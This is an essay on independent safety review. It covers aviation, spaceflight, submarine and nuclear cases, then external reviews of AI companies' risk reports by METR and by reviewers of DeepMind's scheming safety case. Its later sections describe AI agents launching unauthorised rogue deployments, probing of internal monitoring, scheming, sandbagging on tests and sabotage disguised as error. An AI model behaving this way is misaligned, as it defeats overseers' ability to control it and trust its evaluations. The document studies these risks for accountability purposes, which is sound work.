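On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank. This danger had been part of the design for decades.

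The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems had inherited the design from the original manufacturer, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as paperwork. He believed that with proper care they would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

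BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. It did not disclose these proportions when it presented the work to the ministry as complete. The ministry's project team accepted the work and then failed to follow up the open hazards.

QinetiQ could have stopped this. Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and had not read BAE's reports properly. It still supported the sign-off, and he described its approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant". An adviser who had not properly read the reports would have endorsed almost any safety case, so QinetiQ's support was a rubber stamp in the strict sense. That support may also have done harm, because the ministry's staff could tell themselves that an independent expert had checked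 the work.

### Traces of a weak review

Someone who can't repeat a review can still ask for its records, starting with the written comments. If a safety case runs to thousands of pages and the reviewer's only comments are about spelling and layout, he probably didn't test it. But a short list can also mean that he raised the serious problems on an earlier draft, so it is worth asking for the earlier comments and an example of a change the project made because of them.

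The date of the reviewer's appointment also helps show whether a review was genuine. If the company appointed him three weeks before the decision, he had time to trace only a few claims back to the evidence, and any serious objection would have delayed the project. A late review isn't always useless. Lewis's committee started long after publication and still found serious faults, but it had a year to work and no reactor start-up was waiting on its review.

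The most useful records to check are often those of items marked closed. Each should cite a test result, a design change or a reason why the hazard can't arise. If it cites only a plan, a meeting or another document recommending more work, someone has closed the entry without addressing the hazard. Even someone who doesn't understand the technology can pick ten closed items and ask for the evidence. Simply counting the hazards still open or unclassified would have shown that the Nimrod safety case was unfinished.

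## Giving reviewers' objections force

Suppose the reviewer of the ammonia tank finds that its relief valve is too small and says so in writing. The project manager reads the comment, disagrees, and fills the tank anyway. The reviewer was competent and independent, but his objection changed nothing. Whether an objection matters depends on who hears it, who has to answer it, and whether anyone can delay the project.

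### From a comment to a stop

ONR expects people who provide independent challenge to report directly to the company's most senior nuclear safety director and to have access to the board through that director. A reviewer can then take an objection above the project manager without his permission. In the rare case that a reviewer can't resolve a significant concern through the normal chain, the Safety Directors Forum allows the reviewer to take it to the chief executive or a nominated board member. Non-executive directors should also be able to commission independent advice, which helps if the safety director is the one holding back the objection.

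For a serious concern, ONR suggests a formal letter that managers must answer. If they decide not to act, they should record why. A good reason is one the reviewer can check, such as "The reviewer assumed twice as much fuel as the site holds," rather than a bare assertion such as "The valve is adequate." Having to write down and sign a reason may also help managers notice when they don't have one.

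The reviewers can advise managers to halt an activity, but they can't order them to. They have more power at a hold point, where work must wait until named people release it, such as before the first filling of the tank. ONR looks for company rules that require the oversight team's agreement before a new plant starts up or a reactor returns to service.

| Step | What managers must do | Can it stop the work? |
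|---|---|---|
| Access to the safety director and board | Nothing until the board acts | No |
| Advice to halt an activity | Consider it | No |
| Letter of safety concern | Reply, with reasons if they decline to act | No |
| Agreement at a hold point | Obtain it before going on | Yes, under the company's own rules |
| Direction from the regulator | Obey it | Yes, by law |

Once managers accept an objection, someone has to make sure they deal with it. ONR expects the board to see the resulting actions and track them to completion. It also expects a check that each action has solved the problem. If the factory fits a larger valve to the wrong pipe, the tank is still dangerous even though the action is complete.

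These arrangements operate inside the company, so the neighbours may never learn that anyone objected. Publishing the objection and the reply lets other experts judge both. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory committee of outside experts, publishes its letters on reactor safety, and the regulator's staff answer them in writing. But reviewers may write more cautiously for the public, and some published details could help a competitor or an attacker.

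### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall below freezing overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning, at a predicted 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap.

That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by telephone that his engineers would not recommend a launch below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody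 was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Testimony in the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* shows that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. This time, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that, since even on launch day five of the six joints held, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly.

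The engineers' case was weaker than it needed to be. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and someone objected that soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. But the engineers had data from 23 earlier flights. Seals were damaged on all four flights with joints below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 250. That would have been a good answer to the objection about the 75°F flight, though it doesn't prove that the seals would fail at 26°F. An independent reviewer might have found this pattern in an hour.

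There was no such reviewer. The previous July, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had put a constraint on launches because of the seals, but he then waived it himself for six flights in a row. Stanley Reinartz, his superior, decided not to pass on the engineers' objection, so the officials who made the final decision did not know about it. They did not know about the waivers either. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

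Thiokol put its reasons for reversing the recommendation in writing, but a manager read them to NASA over the telephone, and Boisjoly didn't see the final version until the next day. A written reply is a poor safeguard if the people who objected can't answer it before the decision.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The disagreement about the seals was part of a larger one about the Shuttle's reliability. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about one in 100, given by working engineers, to one in 100,000, given by management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

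| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines, per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers who estimated the risk to be more than 300 times lower than they did. Some of the managers' confidence came from treating a near miss as a success. When hot gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three", because in a test the ring had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the ring to erode at all. The erosion was therefore a design failure, as a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would be.

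The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two were lost, or one in 68 flights. If the true risk had been one in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. For the vehicle as a whole, the engineers were roughly right. But the main engines never destroyed a Shuttle. At the independent engineer's higher figure, 2 in 100, the chance of that record was only 7%, compared with 64% at the Marshall engineers' figure. NASA improved the engines over the years, so this comparison isn't entirely fair to the independent engineer, but he was probably too pessimistic.

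### Columbia

The commission told NASA to create a safety office that was independent of the programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA opened the office in July 1986, but it never got that authority, and the programmes still funded the safety staff at the space centres who were supposed to check them. Congressional auditors pointed this out in 1990. NASA did not change the funding, and in 1999 another review found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

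On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the Shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the burden of proof was again reversed, and the engineers had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

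The engineers' analysis was poor. They used a computer model called Crater on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and the people who ran it had recently taken over the job from a more experienced team. The last line of a slide in their briefing mentioned the size mismatch. Managers then cut the 40-minute briefing to a three-minute item for the team in charge of the mission. Several engineers had put their worries in emails that never reached that team, and the safety staff who attended the meetings were largely silent.

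Their silence is easy to understand, even though any employee could, on paper, stop an operation. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center held roles for the centre, the Shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to assess his own work independently. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so the experts' jobs depended on the programmes they oversaw. Price (2023) similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that, in the case of Challenger, institutions with the authority to weigh the engineers' advice already existed but failed.

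The board wanted NASA to create a technical authority that would set the engineering requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

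In 2002 a task force had suggested a simpler arrangement, in which NASA, the contractor and an independent safety office would each hold one of "three keys" and no Shuttle could fly without all three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect, although it agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. A key-holder asked to agree at the end of the process is under the full pressure of the schedule. An authority that controlled waivers would have had six earlier chances to refuse one for Challenger's seals, on days when nobody was waiting on the launch pad.

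### What NASA built

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) describes them as a line of authority that runs parallel to programme management and comes down from NASA's Administrator. They also manage a procedure called formal dissent, in which anyone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough to warrant review can appeal to higher managers, up to the Administrator. In 1986 Boisjoly worked for a contractor and had no comparable route past Reinartz.

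The separation has been hard to maintain. In *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office found that some officials in NASA's human exploration programmes held both programme and technical authority roles, and recommended that NASA end the practice. NASA agreed only in part. The next year, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), NASA considered narrowing the technical authorities' scope but decided against it after staff commented on the proposal. It also kept their independent funding.

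In July 2025, NASA employees used the dissent procedure against the agency's leaders. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* objects to cuts in budgets and staff, to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and to a "culture of organizational silence". According to NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax*, 131 people signed by name and 156 anonymously. NASA's press secretary replied that the reductions were designed to protect safety-critical roles. The signatories chose themselves, so they may not represent the workforce, but it is a bad sign that more than half withheld their names when using a procedure that promises to protect dissent.

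Boeing's Starliner capsule gave the new system its most public test. In June 2024, thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts towards the International Space Station, and it temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre. It docked safely, and Boeing argued that the crew could come home in it. NASA wasn't convinced and brought the capsule back empty in September. The landing went well, but that doesn't mean NASA was wrong. This time the contractor had to show that the flight was safe, and when it couldn't, the astronauts waited for another spacecraft.

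NASA's investigation was less flattering. When Administrator Jared Isaacman released the report on 19 February 2026, he said the "most troubling" failures were in NASA's decision-making and leadership, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. He also declared the flight a Type A mishap, the most serious class, which includes Challenger and Columbia. That comparison can mislead, because the class also covers costly damage and nobody was hurt. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he blamed the delay in classifying the flight on internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track. People inside NASA evidently had some success in resisting the unwelcome label for 20 months. The agency redacted the published report to protect private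 and commercial information (NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026)).

### Submarines that need three agreements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a better model. On 10 April 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, that the reactor had shut down, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found about 14% of those tested to be substandard, but it let the submarine go to sea without testing the rest.

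The Navy started SUBSAFE two months later. It limited how deep existing submarines could dive until each had a new certificate. The programme is meant only to keep water out and to make sure a submarine can surface if some gets in. It doesn't cover fires, torpedoes or collisions.

Three separate authorities share control. A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety and quality organisation verifies that the shipyard has met them. The manager needs approval from both of the others to depart from a requirement. He can choose between designs that the technical authority accepts, but he can't choose a rejected design to save time.

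Navy auditors examine the shipyards' procedures and the individual submarines. They look for "objective quality evidence", meaning a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. For a welded pipe, they need a record of the test on that pipe rather than a foreman's assurance that he welds every pipe carefully. The Navy doesn't certify a submarine without this evidence.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After SUBSAFE began, it lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy has still never lost a certified submarine.

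This impressive record is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 16 sank before 1945, when submarines were much more primitive. Of the three lost between then and SUBSAFE, one caught fire and another collided with a ship. Only Thresher sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE addresses. If the normal rate was one such loss every 18 years, the Navy would have expected three or four between 1963 and 2026, and the chance of none would be about 3%. But that rate is a suspect estimate, because the Navy created the programme in response to that one loss. If the true rate was one in 50 years, the chance of none would be about 28%. Designs and training have also improved, and Britain's Royal Navy, which has its own arrangements, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951.

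The audits can miss things too. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarine hulls. Prosecutors counted more than 240 affected batches. A colleague noticed altered records in 2017, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021. No submarine sank, perhaps because the Navy's requirements leave a large safety margin.

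SUBSAFE probably does work, but the better evidence is its procedure, since an inspector who needs the test result for a particular joint would have stopped Thresher. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cites a 2.9% failure rate for rocket launches that the non-profit Aerospace Corporation had independently verified for the Air Force, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The customers and rockets were different, so verification may explain only part of that gap.

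### Regulators that held back

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood about 10 metres above the sea, and its owner, TEPCO, had designed the defences for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2002, a Japanese government panel warned that a very large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied that warning to the plant and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. That July, a senior executive, Sakae Muto, postponed new defences and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

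The engineers' estimate reached an executive who could act on it, but he asked for more research. That is easier to defend than a refusal, but it also left the sea wall no higher. If TEPCO had followed a rule like ONR's, he would have had to record why the plant could safely run while the research was done.

Japan's regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. It could have ordered TEPCO to prepare for one, but it did not. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission set up by the Japanese parliament to investigate the disaster called it "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that regulators had come to serve the industry's interests, partly because they knew less than the companies.

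A sea wall might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court decided that the state was not liable to residents. The court reasoned that even if the state had ordered a wall based on the estimate, the water would probably have got in, because the real tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. TEPCO could also have sealed the rooms that held the electrical equipment. At Tokai, another plant on the same coast, the owner had raised a wall around the seawater pumps in response to a new estimate from the local government. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came, but two of the three pumps survived and helped to cool the reactor.

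Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. In November 2024, the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. This was its first rejection under the post-Fukushima rules.

Formal independence doesn't guarantee that a regulator will use its powers either. In 2001 staff at America's NRC suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. The company wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides agreed that the plant would close on 16 February. Workers found the cavity in the lid soon afterwards. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare the company money. The aviation regulator's managers also had legal powers when they overruled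 their specialists on Boeing's designs.

### The dispute over the NRC

By law, the NRC has five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party. The statute lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since early 2025, President Donald Trump has brought the agency under much closer control.

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important regulations to the White House for review. A second order, in May, applied only to the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, required the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and reconsider its radiation limits, and cut the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. In June he dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. E&E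 News reported in July that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, a former NRC official who had since worked in the industry, the commission's chairman. The same month, NPR reported that the Department of Energy had rewritten its own safety rules for experimental reactors and shared them with companies before the public saw them. These reactors can run without an NRC licence.

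The administration argues that the NRC has guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm done by a shortage of nuclear power. According to the May order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Delay can lead to deaths if the alternative is a coal plant, and Congress had already passed a bipartisan law in 2024 directing the NRC to work more efficiently. But the comparison leaves out high construction costs and weak demand. The NRC took about four years to license those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the company took more than eleven years to build them.

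Critics, including the former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, reply that a regulator under political control will find it harder to refuse a dangerous design, and that the public will have less reason to trust its approvals. This would also hurt the industry, since other countries have relied on NRC approval when choosing reactors.

The measures differ in how much they threaten a reviewer's freedom. A deadline need not do much harm, because a regulator can meet it by rejecting an incomplete application. Relying on another agency's tests can be sensible if the tests cover the same hazards. Dismissal without cause is worse, because any commissioner who votes against a favoured project must now consider whether the vote will end his career. ONR has this kind of condition in mind when it defines independence. The NRC's approval of the next reactor will therefore be weaker evidence of safety than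 before, though the reactor won't necessarily be unsafe.

### Does a veto blur responsibility?

Many safety managers dislike giving reviewers a veto. They argue that the person who runs the plant should be responsible for its safety, and that if the reviewer must also agree, each may rely on the other. ONR shares this concern and expects line managers to keep primary responsibility even when others advise or challenge them.

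In the Safety Directors Forum's guidance on "concurrence", a reviewer judges whether a manager's intended decision, such as restarting a plant, deserves support. The manager must take the reviewer's findings into account but remains responsible for the decision. This holds even where a company's rules also require the reviewer's agreement at a hold point. The reviewer can then stop the manager from going ahead, but agreement does not oblige the manager to go ahead or excuse him if there is an accident.

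People may still behave as if responsibility had moved to the reviewer. QinetiQ's support may have had this effect on the Nimrod officials. But QinetiQ was only an adviser, so any favourable review carries this danger, and taking away the reviewer's veto would not remove it.

Mistaken objections are a more serious problem. With an absolute veto, the searching reviewers in the earlier example would block slightly more good projects than bad ones. A reviewer with a veto may also become too cautious, because people will blame him for an accident but rarely for a delay. It would be better for an objection to pause the work until someone senior to both sides makes a written decision, by a fixed date and after the reviewer has seen the project's reply. A factory could lose a week this way, which is a small loss if the objection is right about half the time.

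On some questions, though, a senior manager should not have the last word. Price argues that hospital managers should have no power to override their consultants on critical care, however annoying the managers find the consultants. The Columbia board made a similar distinction between technical requirements and a programme manager's decisions. At the ammonia plant, the engineering authority would decide whether the valve was big enough. The manager would decide whether to buy a bigger one, store less ammonia or give up the project, and would remain responsible for that choice.

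## External reviews of AI companies' risk assessments

Outsiders who review an AI company's risk report usually can't delay the company's work. They can tell the company where its argument is weak and, if their agreement with the company allows it, tell the public too. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of company risk reports, all on reports by Anthropic. Anthropic has faced more of this public criticism than its competitors, but only because it let METR review its reports, so the number of reviews isn't evidence that its reports are worse.

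### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do scientists' work might speed up research on weapons, or speed up AI development so much that nobody could control it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind was very low. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic understood AI research better than any other field and treated it as an early indicator for the others.

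Anthropic had little test evidence for the claim about entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer show the limits of its ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

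The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as 16 who each put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. The procedure was still lopsided, because Anthropic did not follow up with the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question.

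The wording could also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's experiments with programmers had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of anyone who had spent little time with the model.

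Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. When METR asked about the follow-up, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" on the grounds that the person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. One answer out of 16 changes little, but readers of the published report could not have found the mistake.

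Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic gave no reason to think that AI research would be automated before other research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought it probably would be, but lacked the expertise to investigate. Second, AI could be dangerous without automating research completely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

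### Right conclusion, inadequate argument

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field after months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but were not enough on their own.

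In the spring, METR could take reassurance from the months of public use, but Anthropic could not have used that evidence to decide whether to release the model. If the model had been dangerous, people might have found out from the harm it did.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. In May it published two versions of the review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the other allows for two revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would make clear that one survey respondent had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Those changes would address METR's complaint about how Anthropic had presented the survey, but not its criticisms of the survey's design or of the argument.

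Publishing both versions was good practice. If a company corrects its report during the review and the reviewer publishes comments only on the corrected text, readers never learn about the mistake. METR told readers to rely on the original version.

Its recommendations could improve the next report more than the two corrections improved this one. It asked Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording and add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested tracking how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power, which might give earlier warning.

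Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but did neither. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

### Assessments that METR built itself

The *Frontier Risk Report* is METR's own assessment of the danger that AI agents inside four companies might start running without permission. Safety reports usually cover a particular model at its release, but this danger arises inside the company and can begin before a model is released.

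METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Some of the evidence came from a three-week exercise in which a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses.

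From August to October, METR studied a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. It asked how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, the same subject as the survey of 16 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews.

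| | *Frontier Risk Report* | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | 12 August to 29 October |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What METR could see | The most capable internal models and their raw reasoning; information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress | Internal benchmark scores, computing use, headcount, AI usage and staff forecasts |
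| Company's control | Could withdraw silently, and redact its own non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
| Redaction statement | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| Main conclusion | Agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", but not highly robust ones | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

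The first report is harder to interpret because a company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before it had approved the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, and a company with embarrassing results would have had more reason to leave than one with good results. Companies that stayed could also remove details without notice to readers, unless METR judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

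METR says it designed the pilot to work out a procedure, and that the pilot did not provide robust accountability. As a first attempt, it was an advance, because four competitors let an outsider examine their unreleased models and publish conclusions the companies could not veto. METR also warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### Conclusions without the evidence

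METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a public guide to faster AI research might increase the risk METR was studying.

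The public can still examine the benchmark analysis, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

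METR settled on "about twice" rather than 1.4 times based on evidence that is mostly secret, so readers have to trust its interpretation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it. The redaction statement at least lets readers see how much they are relying on trust. METR went further in an earlier review, in which it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

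Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a related problem six weeks before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model could score well on a behavioural test only because training has taught it to do well on such tests.

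Access to private documents exposed a difference between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public. In August, the company announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would hardly have known how close that estimate was to two.

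METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This is some evidence that the team's expectations did not determine the result. The result is weaker evidence that METR would publish something Anthropic disliked, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's disagreement about the threshold is better evidence that it would.

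### Reviewing a safety case from public documents

Reviewers with no access to a company's private material can still find serious faults in its argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own that conflict with its developers' intentions. According to DeepMind, a model would need both to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can (stealth) and to understand enough about its own circumstances to plan (situational awareness). DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini was not good enough to succeed.

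*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They first read it separately and wrote down their concerns, to avoid influencing one another. Later they went through the argument claim by claim, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. They set out to show that the system was unsafe in order to counter the natural tendency to look for confirmation.

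Many of the reviewers' concerns were about things the safety case left out. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that would make it more capable. They also could not tell whether the case covered harm from a scheming model combined with a malicious user, or from ordinary mistakes.

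The safety case also needed to explain better when it would stop being valid. DeepMind will be trying to improve some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness, because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required concealment, because both changes went through normal channels and the ordinary checks failed.

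The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it does not show that *severe* harm can happen this way. CrowdStrike is a better example. DeepMind could answer that both were accidents, while its argument is about a model that intends harm and has to conceal it. But if ordinary checks can miss an honest mistake, they may also miss sabotage that looks like one, and such sabotage might require much less stealth than the most skilled people have.

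The reviewers judged the test results moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on those particular tests, but only weak evidence for DeepMind's broader conclusion that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, for example, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. To weigh the evidence, two reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The exercise made them consider the evidence from several angles, but they admit that its results were not directly useful.

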